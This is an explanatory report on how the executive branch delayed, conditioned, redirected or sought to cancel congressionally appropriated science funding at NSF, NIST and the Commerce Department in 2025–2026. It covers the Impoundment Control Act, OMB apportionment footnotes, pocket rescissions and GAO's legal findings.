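# Impoundment and Rescission Disputes over Federal Science Funding, 2025–2026, and the Senate Commerce-Justice-Science Appropriators

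## Appropriations, apportionment and the Impoundment Control Act

*Impoundment Control Act*, a guide by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines impoundment as any action or inaction by the executive branch that delays or withholds money Congress has enacted. GAO is the agency of Congress that reviews and reports impoundments. Under the US Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit money for a stated purpose within a stated period. Congress writes that law, and the president and the agencies carry it out. To cancel enacted money, a president needs another law, called a rescission.

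Starting in 2025, the Trump administration delayed, redirected or cancelled some of the science funding that Congress had appropriated. The affected agencies included the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of research at US universities, and the Commerce Department, including its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Much of the dispute concerns the rules on how long an appropriation remains available and who may withhold it.

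### The CJS bill and its authors

Congress funds NSF and the Commerce Department, including NIST, through the annual Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS) appropriations bill. A subcommittee of the Senate Appropriations Committee drafts the Senate's version. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, chairs the subcommittee, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Susan Collins of Maine chairs the full committee, and Patty Murray of Washington is its senior Democrat.

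For fiscal 2026, which runs from October 2025 through September 2026, the administration asked for $3.9 billion for NSF, 56.9 percent less than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion and the House committee $7.0 billion. The final law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–74* (2026), provides $8.75 billion across NSF's six accounts. The House passed the compromise 397–28 and the Senate 82–15, with the administration's support, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill* puts the whole CJS bill at $78.011 billion, with $11.132 billion for Commerce. NIST received about $1.85 billion, though some $663 million of that goes to local projects that members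 of Congress chose.

The bill also pays for much of the government's civilian work on artificial intelligence. NIST's research account covers its AI standards work and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. NSF funds AI research at universities. The administration's 2026 request set aside $655.2 million for AI at NSF, 3.1 percent above the 2024 level, but would have cut the agency's computer science directorate by 65 percent.

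Neither agency's research account has a line for AI in the statute. Congress appropriates a lump sum and puts most of the detail in an explanatory statement published with the bill. That statement is legally binding only where the statute makes it so. The 2026 Act does this for NSF's education account, by requiring at least the amount in the statement's table for each purpose, but not for NSF's main research account. NSF could therefore spend its main research account in full, underfund AI, and still comply with every dollar figure in the statute.

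### From enactment to a signed grant

Congress gave NSF $7,176.5 million for research in fiscal 2026. The money became available on January 23, 2026, when the president signed the Commerce-Justice-Science (CJS) bill, almost four months into the fiscal year.

Occasionally, money that Congress appropriates never becomes available to an agency. In the 2025 law, Congress labelled $234 million for NSF construction, but not NSF's research money, as emergency funding. The label took effect only if the president agreed. Trump did not agree, so NSF never had the construction money to spend.

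The appropriation then goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. The Antideficiency Act, which is meant to keep agencies from running out of money early, requires an apportionment, a legally binding plan that releases the appropriation in parts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments* (2025), OMB must act by 20 days before the fiscal year starts or 30 days after the appropriation becomes law, whichever is later. For the 2026 CJS money, the deadline was the second date, February 22. Until OMB acts, agencies usually operate under an automatic apportionment, whose amount they calculate from a formula in an OMB bulletin.

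OMB can divide the money by calendar quarter, by project, or by both, and it can attach footnotes. A type A footnote has legal force and can make money unavailable until something happens, such as the agency delivering a document to OMB. An official who commits the money anyway risks violating the Antideficiency Act. Type B footnotes are only informational. NSF's money can therefore stall at OMB because the apportionment comes late, the first installment is small, or NSF has not met a condition in a type A footnote.

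Section 528 of the 2026 Act also required NSF to send Congress a spending plan, signed by the agency head, within 45 days of enactment, by March 9. If NSF later wants to eliminate a program or cut one by 5 percent, section 505 requires it to notify the House and Senate Appropriations Committees 30 days ahead. The committees cannot veto the change under that section, so a program may lose money meant for it even if NSF keeps the funds.

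The next step is obligation, the binding commitment to spend, which for NSF usually means signing a grant. An agency can stop the money at this step without a formal order by not issuing a call for proposals or not acting on completed reviews. It may also lack the staff to make awards. The account that pays for running NSF and managing its awards received $355 million in 2026, $93 million below the 2025 level and the amount the administration had requested.

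A signed grant is safer than an unsigned one, but NSF can still terminate it and take back any money the university has not yet earned. NSF may commit the recovered money to another project only if the appropriation has not expired.

### How long the money lasts

Delay does different damage to different accounts. Under section 502 of the 2026 Act, money lasts one fiscal year unless the text expressly provides otherwise. For most NSF and NIST funds it does:

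| Account | Fiscal 2026 amount | Last day for new obligations |
|---|---|---|
| NSF research | $7,176.5 million | September 30, 2027; up to $700 million for polar work has no end date |
| NSF education | $938.3 million | September 30, 2027 |
| NSF major equipment and construction | $251.0 million | None |
| NSF operations and award management | $355.0 million | September 30, 2026 |
| NIST research and services | $1,249.2 million | None |
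| NIST industrial technology | $212.0 million | None |
| NIST construction | $385.9 million | None |

NSF has two fiscal years to award the money in its research account. If OMB or NSF had held our dollar through September 2026, NSF would still have had twelve months to award it, but a limited staff would have had to award the next year's money at the same time. If a hold lasts through September 30, 2027, NSF can no longer use the dollar for a new grant. OMB must also apportion the money again for the second year, because an apportionment cannot outlast the fiscal year for which OMB issued it.

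NIST's money does not expire, so delay alone only postpones its use. But OMB must apportion the balances again every year, and no deadline forces it to decide whether to release them. Congress is also more likely to cancel money that sits unused. In section 521 of the same Act, the appropriators cancelled $60 million at the Economic Development Administration, another Commerce agency, and took it only from older appropriations with no end date.

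### The Impoundment Control Act of 1974

For most of American history, no statute limited how long a president could withhold an appropriation. Presidents and agency heads treated the amounts as ceilings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025), and usually left money unspent for undisputed reasons. Thomas Jefferson reported in 1803 that $50,000 for gunboats remained unspent because affairs on the Mississippi had turned peaceful. Richard Nixon, however, claimed authority to withhold money from programs he opposed. Senator Hubert Humphrey estimated the withheld total at more than $10 billion in 1971; other estimates reached $18 billion. Several courts ruled against the administration, and in 1974 Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act by votes of 401–6 in the House and 75–0 in the Senate.

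The Act presumes that the executive branch will commit appropriated money, replacing the view that an appropriation is only a ceiling on spending. It also removed an Antideficiency Act provision that had let officials set funds aside because of "other developments" after enactment. Any withholding must now fit one of two categories.

A deferral is a temporary hold. The president must send both chambers a special message giving the amount, the account and projects affected, the length of the hold, the reasons and legal authority for it, and its likely effects. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* and the sections that follow it allow a deferral only to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings from changed requirements or greater efficiency, or where another law specifically permits one. Disagreement with the program is not a permitted reason. The president cannot propose a deferral that lasts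 past the end of the fiscal year. The definition of a deferral also covers "inaction which effectively precludes" obligation, so an agency that stops making grants may be deferring money even if nobody ordered a freeze.

A president may lawfully propose a rescission, the permanent cancellation of funds, because of a policy disagreement. The president sends a special message, and the agency may then withhold the money for 45 calendar days of continuous session. During that period, the Senate can pass a rescission bill with limited debate, so supporters do not need the usual 60 votes. If Congress does not finish a bill in time, the agency must make the money available, and the president cannot propose the same funds for rescission again. Congress missed the deadline in 2018, and GAO's July 2018 decision, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, treated the 45 days as over and the funds as due for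 release. The Rescissions Act of 2025 was the first successful use of this process by a president since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

Days do not count toward the 45-day period when either chamber is away for more than three days and has set a date to return. If a Congress ends before the 45 days are up, the law treats the message as sent again on the first day of the next Congress, and the count restarts. Even with no recess, a message that arrives in late August cannot complete its 45 days by September 30. Money that expires that night can therefore lapse while Congress is still entitled to consider the request, which is known as a pocket rescission. GAO holds that the Act forbids this. NIST's money cannot lapse this way because it does not expire, and NSF's 2026 research money becomes vulnerable only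 in the late summer of 2027.

GAO enforces these rules, within limits. Its head, the Comptroller General, reviews every special message. If officials withhold money and the president sends no message, the Comptroller General must report the withholding to Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Proposed deferrals of budget authority* and its neighboring sections, that report has the same legal effect as the missing message. If an agency still refuses to release money, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington. FindLaw's text of *Suits by Comptroller General* requires GAO to first file an explanation with Congress and wait 25 days of continuous session, and money near its expiry could easily lapse during that wait.

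GAO has used this power to sue only once, in the 1975 case *Staats v. Ford*. Both sides asked the court to dismiss the case after the agency resumed using the funds, so no case under the provision has reached a final ruling. In an October 2026 Politico story, excerpted in the fedbudgetguy newsletter's *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, Collins offered a more practical explanation for GAO's restraint. She said GAO had only an acting head, who was understandably wary of suing without direct approval from Congress.

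### Apportionment footnotes and the Ukraine precedent

The best-known impoundment made through an apportionment footnote involved military aid to Ukraine. Congress had appropriated $250 million to the Defense Department for Ukraine's security forces, available until September 30, 2019. In May the department certified that Ukraine had met the reform conditions and described what it planned to buy. On July 25 OMB issued an apportionment with a footnote that barred new obligations until August 5, "to determine the best use of such funds." OMB extended the hold repeatedly, using nine apportionments in all. In the early footnotes, OMB stated its understanding that the pause would not prevent timely spending, but it omitted that statement from August 20 on. It lifted the hold on September 12, after withholding about $214 million.

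Van Hollen asked the Comptroller General about the hold at a Senate hearing that October and followed up with a letter. GAO answered in *Office of Management and Budget—Withholding of Ukraine Security Assistance* (2020). OMB had defended the footnotes as a programmatic delay, one that arises from the ordinary running of a program and that GAO does not count as an impoundment. It argued that working out policy is part of carrying out a program, so a pause for policy review must be programmatic too. GAO rejected this argument, reasoning that in a programmatic delay an agency is making reasonable efforts to commit the money but something outside the program prevents it. Here the department had its plan ready, and the only obstacle was OMB. Since OMB's stated purpose was to avoid a conflict with the president's foreign policy, GAO classed the hold as a deferral for policy reasons and found that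 OMB had broken the law.

The decision came too late to affect the funds. OMB had released them four months earlier, and Congress had already preserved the unspent balance by cancelling and re-enacting it three days before it expired. GAO also did not object to every hold by apportionment. *Application of the Impoundment Control Act to 2019 Apportionment Letters* (GAO, 2022) reviewed OMB's handling of State Department military financing in the same summer and found it a reasonable exercise of programmatic discretion. A footnote that holds research money until an agency submits a spending plan could plausibly be permissible or not, depending on why OMB wants the plan and how long the review takes.

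The Ukraine case also showed how little Congress knew about apportionments, which OMB had rarely made public. In the fiscal 2022 appropriations law, Congress ordered OMB to post each apportionment online within two business days of approval, with an explanation of any footnote. The law also requires agencies to alert the appropriations and budget committees when an apportionment is late, makes funding conditional, or may hinder the agency from committing money prudently. A year later, Congress made the public website a permanent requirement.

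OMB took down its apportionment website in March 2025. Its director, Russell Vought, wrote that apportionments contain "sensitive, predecisional, and deliberative information." GAO replied that a legally binding decision cannot, by definition, be predecisional. That seems right, since OMB cannot easily call a footnote a draft while requiring the agency to follow it. After litigation, OMB restored part of the material. In December 2025 Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, complained that OMB was still posting only some of what the law requires, despite a court order. The federal district court in Washington ruled in January 2026 that OMB was violating the disclosure law. By May the dispute was before an appeals court, where Murray and her House counterpart, Rosa DeLauro, filed a brief defending the website.

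## How funds were held back at NSF, NIST and the Commerce Department

### Refused emergency designations

The administration first refused a large amount of NSF money before OMB had any of it to apportion. In March 2025 Congress passed a continuing resolution, a law that extends funding, usually near the previous year's levels, when the regular spending bills have not been enacted. About $12.4 billion of the money was labeled emergency spending, and the label required the president's agreement. The label was mostly a way to fund some programs above the legal caps on total spending, which appropriators did under a bipartisan side deal from 2023.

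Trump approved 16 of the emergency provisions and rejected 11, according to *Millions in science funding in limbo after Trump's rejection* (Picon, 2025). The rejected money included NSF's entire $234 million construction account and $100 million for weather satellites and radar at the Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Vought had recommended the split in a memo to Trump, writing that "None of the spending is truly for emergency needs." Trump gave Congress the same reason, writing that it had "improperly designated" the 11 accounts, according to APS News' *NSF construction budget defunded as Trump challenges 'emergency' spending*.

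Collins and Murray objected in a March 27 letter to Vought that the law gave Trump "a binary choice" to agree with all of Congress's emergency designations or with none. Under their reading, a president who wants to stop one emergency item has to give up all the others. They did not argue that a computing center or an Antarctic pier was an emergency. Vought's reading lets the president strike items one at a time without a rescission message or a vote in Congress, which comes close to a line-item veto, the power to cancel single items in a bill while signing the rest. The White House did not immediately respond to Picon's request for comment.

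If a court had adopted the senators' all-or-none reading of the law, it might have treated Trump's partial approval as no approval, and the agencies might have lost more money than they did from his rejections. Collins and Murray both warned that the roughly $9 billion he had approved could also be in danger, including $450 million for human exploration at NASA. In January 2026, AIP's budget tracker *FY2026 National Science Foundation* (2026) still listed the $234 million as money the administration had declined to spend.

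Murray's office said the NSF money would have paid for a computing facility in Texas to support AI research. NSF had asked for $154 million in 2025 for this project, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which will house an academic supercomputer. NSF expected the facility to run AI applications a hundred times better than its leading existing system and had planned to open it in 2026.

On July 13, 2025, OMB approved a transfer of $23.4 million, exactly a tenth of the rejected amount, from NSF's research account to construction, according to OpenOMB's *Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction* (2025). Even if NSF had spent all of it in Texas, it would have covered only 15 percent of the year's request for the facility. For 2026, the administration itself requested $251 million for NSF construction, and Congress provided it. This was only $17 million more than the 2024 level,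 so it restored the annual budget but did not replace the funding lost in 2025.

### Late and conditional apportionments

OMB's apportionment website was offline from March to August 2025, so outsiders could not check what conditions OMB was setting. The nonprofit Protect Democracy could not update OpenOMB, its searchable copy of the data. In August OMB released about 1,800 documents. *Trump Administration Abused Spending Safeguards to Advance Its Agenda*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CBPP, counted more than 100 apportionments from those months that withheld money until the agency and OMB had an "agreed-upon spending plan." In over half of them, OMB also told the agency to describe how its plan fit the administration's priorities. Earlier administrations had rarely set such conditions.

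NSF largely escaped this in 2025. On August 21 OMB (2025) published the footnote explanations it had left out during the blackout. The only NSF entry in its list for science and natural resource agencies was for the inspector general's account, and the only explanation was that the account had received or might receive an automatic apportionment. OMB had released NSF's research money for the full year without a type A footnote, according to OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*. The slowdown in NSF's grants that year therefore did not come from a condition in that apportionment.

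OMB was stricter in 2026. Its successive apportionments of NSF's two-year research money went as follows:

| Version | Money for NSF's own research programs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the full-year release | $2,305.9 million | None |
| February 2026 | $6,678.1 million | Usable ten business days after NSF delivers a spending plan |
| Next version | $6,678.1 million | Plan due within 15 days, money usable in the meantime |
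| Spring 2026 | $6,476.5 million | None |

In the February version, OMB made the money available "ten business days after the agency provides OMB with a detailed spend plan," according to OpenOMB. In the plan, NSF had to break down the funding, describe its activities, and list key milestones and expected contracts. Until then, it could commit money "only as necessary for Federal salary and payroll expenses," or where the law otherwise required a payment. The condition covered all money NSF had not yet obligated, including what was left of the $2.3 billion it had been free to use. OMB had nearly tripled the research money nominally available to NSF, but the condition temporarily blocked the agency from making new grants with any of it.

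OMB put the same condition on NSF's education and polar money. OpenOMB's *Agency Operations and Award Management* shows that OMB also applied it to the operations account, where a delay is more serious because the money lasts only one year.

OMB then replaced the condition with a softer one. It released the research money "with the understanding that" NSF would send a plan within 15 calendar days, according to OpenOMB. By spring it had removed that footnote too. The $201.6 million drop in the last row of the table was a transfer rather than a cut, since OpenOMB shows the same amount arriving in NSF's polar programs.

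OMB's demand on NSF was milder than the 2025 conditions that CBPP found elsewhere. NSF had to deliver a plan but did not need OMB's agreement, though ten business days gave OMB time to object. OMB said it wanted to "better understand how the agency intends to obligate" the money. That sounds like ordinary supervision, and GAO might well accept it if the review was short. Vought, however, has claimed much broader authority for OMB. *White House stalls release of approved US science budgets*, Briefly's summary of a *Nature* report, notes that he has called OMB's funding role an "indispensable statutory tool" and said that OMB can provide less than Congress appropriated. DeLauro and Murray demanded that OMB release the science money as the law requires.

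### Short releases at NIST and NOAA

NIST waited longer than NSF for a full-year release. On February 21, one day before its deadline, OMB (2026) signed a letter giving the Commerce Department "an additional 15 calendar days" of funding for 16 accounts, including all three of NIST's and most of NOAA's. On March 6, OMB released another 15 days of funding for NIST's laboratory and construction accounts and NOAA's main operating account. On March 20, it extended funding for the same three accounts through April 10.

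OMB apportioned NIST's laboratory account for the full year on April 10, 47 days after the February 22 deadline. It could say that it had acted on time because it had apportioned some money by that deadline. NIST kept the funds, but the arrangement caused delays and made planning harder. A laboratory that receives money two weeks at a time cannot easily sign a yearlong contract or hire someone.

NIST also had to get its 2026 spending plan through an executive branch review, according to the budget timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

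OMB placed an additional condition on NOAA in the March 20 letter, which released $67.2 million specifically for grants and cooperative agreements "approved by the Secretary of Commerce." NOAA's program staff therefore needed a cabinet official's approval to award the money. Six months later, NOAA was among the agencies furthest behind on grants, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). NOAA did not answer Quinn's questions about why.

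The 2026 law provided $175 million for NIST's Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centers that advises smaller manufacturers. On March 8, 2026, OMB made $87.5 million available immediately and held back the rest in two installments of $43.75 million, one until April 1 and the other until July 1, according to OpenOMB's *Industrial Technology Services*. OMB had not staged the centers' money this way in 2025. Still, the schedule gave NIST access to the full amount three months before the fiscal year ended, so the hold is hard to call an impoundment unless OMB failed to release an installment.

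The public apportionments show no hold aimed at NIST's AI money. The only footnote OMB attached to the laboratory account in April 2026 lets NIST use up to 1 percent of the appropriation to pay old bills from cancelled accounts. The short releases before April slowed the whole account, including AI work. One AI project is partly visible in the records because its money came from outside NIST's appropriation. A government fund for modernizing technology gave NIST $5.7 million for a project called Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future, according to OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*. OMB apportioned NIST's money from that fund in 2025 and 2026 without restricting it.

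Most of NIST's AI work has no separate line in the apportionments, so a cut that NIST made to it on its own would not appear there. NIST's plans suggest that it intended to protect this work. Congress had reduced funding for the laboratory programs slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, and NIST (2026) planned to take the reduction from areas other than measurements and standards for critical and emerging technologies.

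### Research money held inside NSF

By spring 2026 OMB had given NSF unconditional access to its research money, but NSF was still making few grants. Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks federal grants, found that nine months into the fiscal year NSF had spent 20 percent of its budget and made 30 percent as many awards as it usually had by that point before Trump returned to office. From June 4 through June 12 NSF made no awards. The group searched NSF's records and found no comparable midyear pauses between 1970 and 2025 other than those explained by a budget crisis.

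On June 12, the last day of the pause, NSF submitted a spending plan to OMB. Six days later, according to a memo obtained by *Science* (van Deelen 2026), managers in one unit of the mathematics and physical sciences directorate learned that their budget would be 30 percent below the 2025 level of $260 million. They were also told to "pull back any award recommendations in the queue" and not to tell researchers. The biology directorate lost $200 million. The sequence suggests that NSF stopped making awards while it redrew its budget, but the agency has not confirmed this.

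NSF employees suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a White House-backed initiative NSF had announced in May. Mervis reports in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that NSF planned to give perhaps half a dozen teams up to $300 million each over six years, but did not say where the money would come from. Congress had provided none for X-Labs in the 2026 budget. One X-Labs topic is AI for physical systems. NSF is funding the teams through "other transactions," flexible agreements outside the rules for ordinary grants.

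Press reports said NSF was holding back about $1 billion for the initiative in August and $1.4 billion in October, or 14 to 20 percent of the $7.18 billion research account. In late August, when OMB apportioned the account for its second year, it expected NSF to carry a total of $1.7 billion in unspent research money past September 30, OpenOMB shows. That is 24 percent of the account, and slightly more than the $1.5 billion cost of X-Labs. A year earlier NSF had carried over just $23.5 million, according to OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities* (2025). The $1.7 billion probably includes some ordinary late awards, but a balance 72 times larger is not routine.

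By mid-September NSF had made 6,200 grants, against 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that, Quinn reported. The money committed was down from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion. Other causes may have contributed. That spring, *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) found signs that NSF was limiting grants to certain universities. NSF has offered no public explanation, and a spokesperson who replied to Quinn's questions provided no information.

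Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a newsletter on science policy, compared NSF's plan for 2026 with its 2024 budget. The research account was exactly the same size in both years. NSF's technology and partnerships directorate, which runs X-Labs, grew 46 percent to $901 million. The six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16 percent, and each fell further than Congress had instructed NSF to allow. Biology lost 27 percent and the social sciences 40 percent. Part of that money went to the technology directorate, and most of the rest went to programs that span several fields, agency support and polar research. In November 2026 researchers sued over NSF's plan to phase out the social science unit, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*.

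On the public evidence, redirection followed by carryover describes NSF's handling of the money better than impoundment does. The lump-sum appropriation gives NSF fairly wide legal room to redirect money from traditional programs, and NSF can lawfully carry the money over until September 30, 2027. The argument for impoundment is that NSF delayed spending money it could have used at once. Program managers already had awards in the queue, so NSF faced no outside obstacle of the kind that causes a typical programmatic delay. NSF could answer that launching a new program takes time and that it is choosing between two lawful uses. The argument for impoundment becomes much stronger if NSF lets the money expire or is found to have held it simply to spend less.

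In the previous year, fiscal 2025, NSF committed about $8.17 billion, roughly the same as in 2024, but made about 8,800 new research grants, down from 11,000. This was not an impoundment, because NSF had committed the money. *Science*, as summarized by Briefly, attributed the drop to how NSF paid for grants. NSF often funds a project through a continuing grant, which it pays in yearly installments. In 2025 it cut new continuing grants from 2,600 to 1,100 and paid some existing ones ahead of schedule. Paying for several years at once uses more of the current budget on each project. An anonymous employee said the aim was to limit NSF's future commitments in case Congress accepted Trump's proposed cuts. Congress rejected those cuts for 2026, but by then NSF had already made about 2,200 fewer new grants.

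### Cancelled semiconductor research awards

The largest sum at the Commerce Department came from outside the annual CJS bill. Congress had provided $11 billion for advanced microelectronics research under the CHIPS program, its effort to rebuild the US semiconductor industry. NIST's accounts hold much of the money. GAO found in an August 6, 2026 report that Commerce had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion, according to a summary by the political news service Legis1. Commerce said it needed to align the program with the administration's current priorities.

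In 2025 Commerce cancelled the award for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research center that Congress had required by law. It also cancelled or paused awards in a program on advanced packaging, the technology for combining chips into a working unit. It did not renew the charter of the program's industry advisory committee. Commerce had a plan to reestablish the center, but GAO judged it too vague to show that the new version would meet the law's requirements. GAO recommended that Commerce develop detailed plans for the center and the committee and decide promptly on the two remaining packaging awards. Commerce has until August 2027 to respond.

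The money is still available. In March 2026 OMB apportioned $6.79 billion for the semiconductor center and $2.74 billion for packaging research, up from $4.29 billion and $1.41 billion in the 2025 apportionment that OpenOMB records. In the March apportionment, OMB also dropped its earlier plan to keep $2 billion of CHIPS research money for fiscal 2027. It attached no footnote blocking either program, so the delay lies with Commerce.

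GAO wrote the report as part of a series that Congress ordered on the CHIPS program, and its recommendations concern the program's legal requirements rather than the Impoundment Control Act. Cancelling an award is not in itself an impoundment if the agency promptly commits the money to another project for the same purpose. That defense becomes harder to make the longer Commerce leaves the billions unawarded, because the Act also covers inaction. But the money has no expiration date that would force Commerce to decide what to do with it.

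## Rescission requests, pocket rescissions and the GAO's legal findings

### Three requests and the calendar

Between June 2025 and September 2026, Trump sent Congress three special messages asking it to cancel funding. Congress passed a bill in response to the first. The funding in the other two expired before Congress voted, because Trump sent them too late in the fiscal year for the 45-day review period to finish.

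| | June 3, 2025 | August 28, 2025 | September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount requested | $9.4 billion | $4.9 billion | $810 million |
| Accounts | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Days left in the fiscal year | 119 | 33 | 5 |
| End of the 45-day period | July 18 | October 23 | November 9 at the earliest |
| NSF or NIST money | None | None | None |
| Other Commerce money | None | None | $10 million |

The first request, the White House's *Proposed Rescissions of Budgetary Resources* (2025), covered foreign aid, the United States Institute of Peace and public broadcasting. Its review period ended with 74 days left in the fiscal year. If Congress had refused, agencies would have had to release the money with time left to spend it, so the administration needed Congress to approve the cuts. Congress dropped a $400 million cut to a global AIDS program and cancelled about $9 billion in the Rescissions Act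 of 2025, which Trump signed on July 24.

Trump sent the second request to the House in late August, but the Senate did not receive it until September 8. The Impoundment Control Act requires delivery to both chambers on the same day, so GAO counted from the later date and projected that the 45-day period would end on October 23. All 15 accounts expired before then, on September 30. The third request came five days before the funds expired, when the House was out of session until after the November elections. Even if both chambers had stayed in session, the 45-day period would have run to November 9.

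None of the three requests included NSF or NIST money. The August 2025 list consisted of State Department and international assistance accounts. The 2026 list included $10 million from Commerce's Minority Business Development Agency, a non-science agency funded through the CJS bill. The item closest to science was $28 million for health research that the administration considered wasteful or duplicative, according to Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026). The largest item was $567 million for refugee and migrant services at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

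NSF had little research money to lose this way in September 2026, because it had carried almost none of its fiscal 2025 appropriation into the second year. It could lose much more in September 2027, when whatever remains of the $1.7 billion that OMB expected it to carry over will expire.

Collins said OMB had "intentionally withheld these funds for months" to carry out the 2026 cancellation. Budget records only partly support her. Carlile (2026), in *The Rescission Package at Year-End*, found that the refugee account looked normal through August, with $141.1 million of its expiring money uncommitted. In the last week of September, HHS moved $383.5 million in shelter grant costs from the expiring appropriation to newer ones. The grants' totals did not change, but the expiring balance was $567.5 million at the end of the year, almost exactly what OMB withheld.

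The Commerce item is also odd. The minority business agency made no new grants in fiscal 2025, then awarded $20.8 million across 12 grants on September 14, 2026. On September 29, OMB withheld $10 million from the same fiscal 2026 appropriation. Carlile acknowledges that the records do not show why officials took these steps. But the refugee account shows that an agency with overlapping multiyear appropriations can increase the balance that lapses, largely through bookkeeping, and NSF's research account also has overlapping appropriations.

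### The reported deferral package

Press accounts in 2025 described another plan, a package of deferrals worth about $30 billion that would have included NSF and NOAA money. The deferrals would have delayed spending without cancelling it, at least for appropriations that lasted beyond September 2025, such as NSF's fiscal 2025 research money. They would have been lawful only if made for a reason other than disagreement with the programs.

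The administration does not appear to have sent the package. Vought's cover letter to the White House's *September Cumulative ICA Report* (2025), the status report that the Act requires, lists only the 37 rescission proposals in the June and August messages. GAO's guide to the Act also lists only those two messages for 2025. The press accounts are therefore evidence of what OMB was considering, but not of a formal deferral at NSF or NOAA.

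### The argument over pocket rescissions

GAO and the White House disagree about what happens when money expires during the 45 days. The White House argues that the Act allows pocket rescissions because it does not expressly prohibit them, according to Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). On this view, the president may withhold the money for the full period and must release it only afterward. If the appropriation has expired by then, the agency has nothing left to release. OMB's August 2025 revision of Circular A-11, its budget manual for agencies, reflects the same position.

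Under the Act, money the president proposes to rescind must become available unless Congress completes a bill cancelling it. GAO concluded in 2018 that the agency must therefore receive the money in time to commit it prudently before it expires, even if the 45-day period has not ended. In its review of the 2026 request, GAO wrote that the president "may not force the expiration of budget authority" that Congress enacted and did not rescind.

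Some history supports OMB's position. Its general counsel, Mark Paoletta, pointed out in a 2018 letter to GAO that Jimmy Carter sent several rescission proposals in July 1977 and that money from two of them lapsed that September 30. In one case the withholding period had not yet ended, and in the other it had ended five days earlier, according to The Washington Times (2025). GAO concedes that its position "has evolved over time," which it attributes to new Supreme Court cases and amendments to the Act. But Carter sent his proposals at least two months before the money expired, so they are a weak precedent for a request that leaves five days.

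GAO's reading fits the purpose of the Act better. Congress created a procedure for the president to ask permission to cancel funds, but under OMB's reading, a president who asks late enough can let the funds expire even if Congress refuses. GAO's case is weakened by the fact that Congress set no deadline for sending a request and allowed a 45-day hold without mentioning expiration. Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* relies on that hold, describing Trump's 2025 action as a temporary withholding while Congress considered his request.

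Republican senators are divided. Collins called the 2026 cancellation illegal, while John Kennedy of Louisiana, another Republican appropriator, has defended pocket rescissions. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said many senators agreed with some of the cuts, but he also said he expected litigation over the process (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*).

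The Supreme Court has considered a pocket rescission once, in a preliminary order. Aid groups sued over the 2025 foreign aid money, and a district judge ordered the administration to spend it. On September 26, 2025, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, the Court suspended that order as it applied to about $4 billion. It reasoned that the administration had "made a sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act barred the groups' lawsuit, and that the likely harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared greater than the harm to the groups.

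The Court added that its order "should not be read as a final determination on the merits." It did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful, although some press accounts described the order as a ruling that the administration could cancel the money. The reasoning about who may sue could apply to any agency, but the foreign affairs reasoning would matter little in a case about NSF grants.

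### How GAO tests a research agency

GAO also reviews cases in which an agency withholds money without sending a message to Congress. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services—National Institutes of Health* (2025) concerns NIH, the largest public funder of US biomedical research and the closest comparison to NSF.

GAO found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) terminated more than 1,800 grants between February and June 2025. In January, its parent department, HHS, had also stopped sending notices of grant review meetings to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NIH must give public notice of those meetings and cannot award grants without the reviews. It published no notices from January 22 to March 3, so for a time it was largely unable to fund new projects.

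GAO then found that NIH had committed $12.8 billion from February through June 2025, down from $20.6 billion in the same months of 2024. New awards in the first three months of 2025 came to 60 percent of the previous year's amount. Slow spending alone does not violate the Act, which sets no rate at which agencies must spend. GAO needed evidence that officials intended to withhold the money, and found it in the terminations and the halted notices.

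HHS replied that the pause had ended. It said NIH had held or scheduled 837 review meetings from March 24 through June 30, 186 more than in the same period of 2024. But NIH's new awards had stayed below the previous year's level in every month from February through June. HHS gave GAO no figures on its current commitments and, when asked for the apportionments, said OMB had them.

The executive branch has the burden of justifying a withholding, and GAO concluded that HHS had not met it and that NIH had violated the Impoundment Control Act. The evidence of a delay is strong, but GAO published its decision on August 5, with eight weeks left in the fiscal year, so it could not show that NIH would let the money expire. GAO also based its conclusion partly on HHS's failure to answer, so fuller records might have changed it.

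Two weeks earlier, GAO had reached the opposite result in *Department of the Interior—Applicability of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), finding that a thirty-day pause in a water recycling program was a programmatic delay. Interior had paused the program under an executive order directing agencies to review their spending. It resumed payments on February 19, made no changes to its funding plans, and told GAO it would use the rest of the money. The $450 million appropriation had no expiration date, and the law gave Interior considerable discretion in choosing projects.

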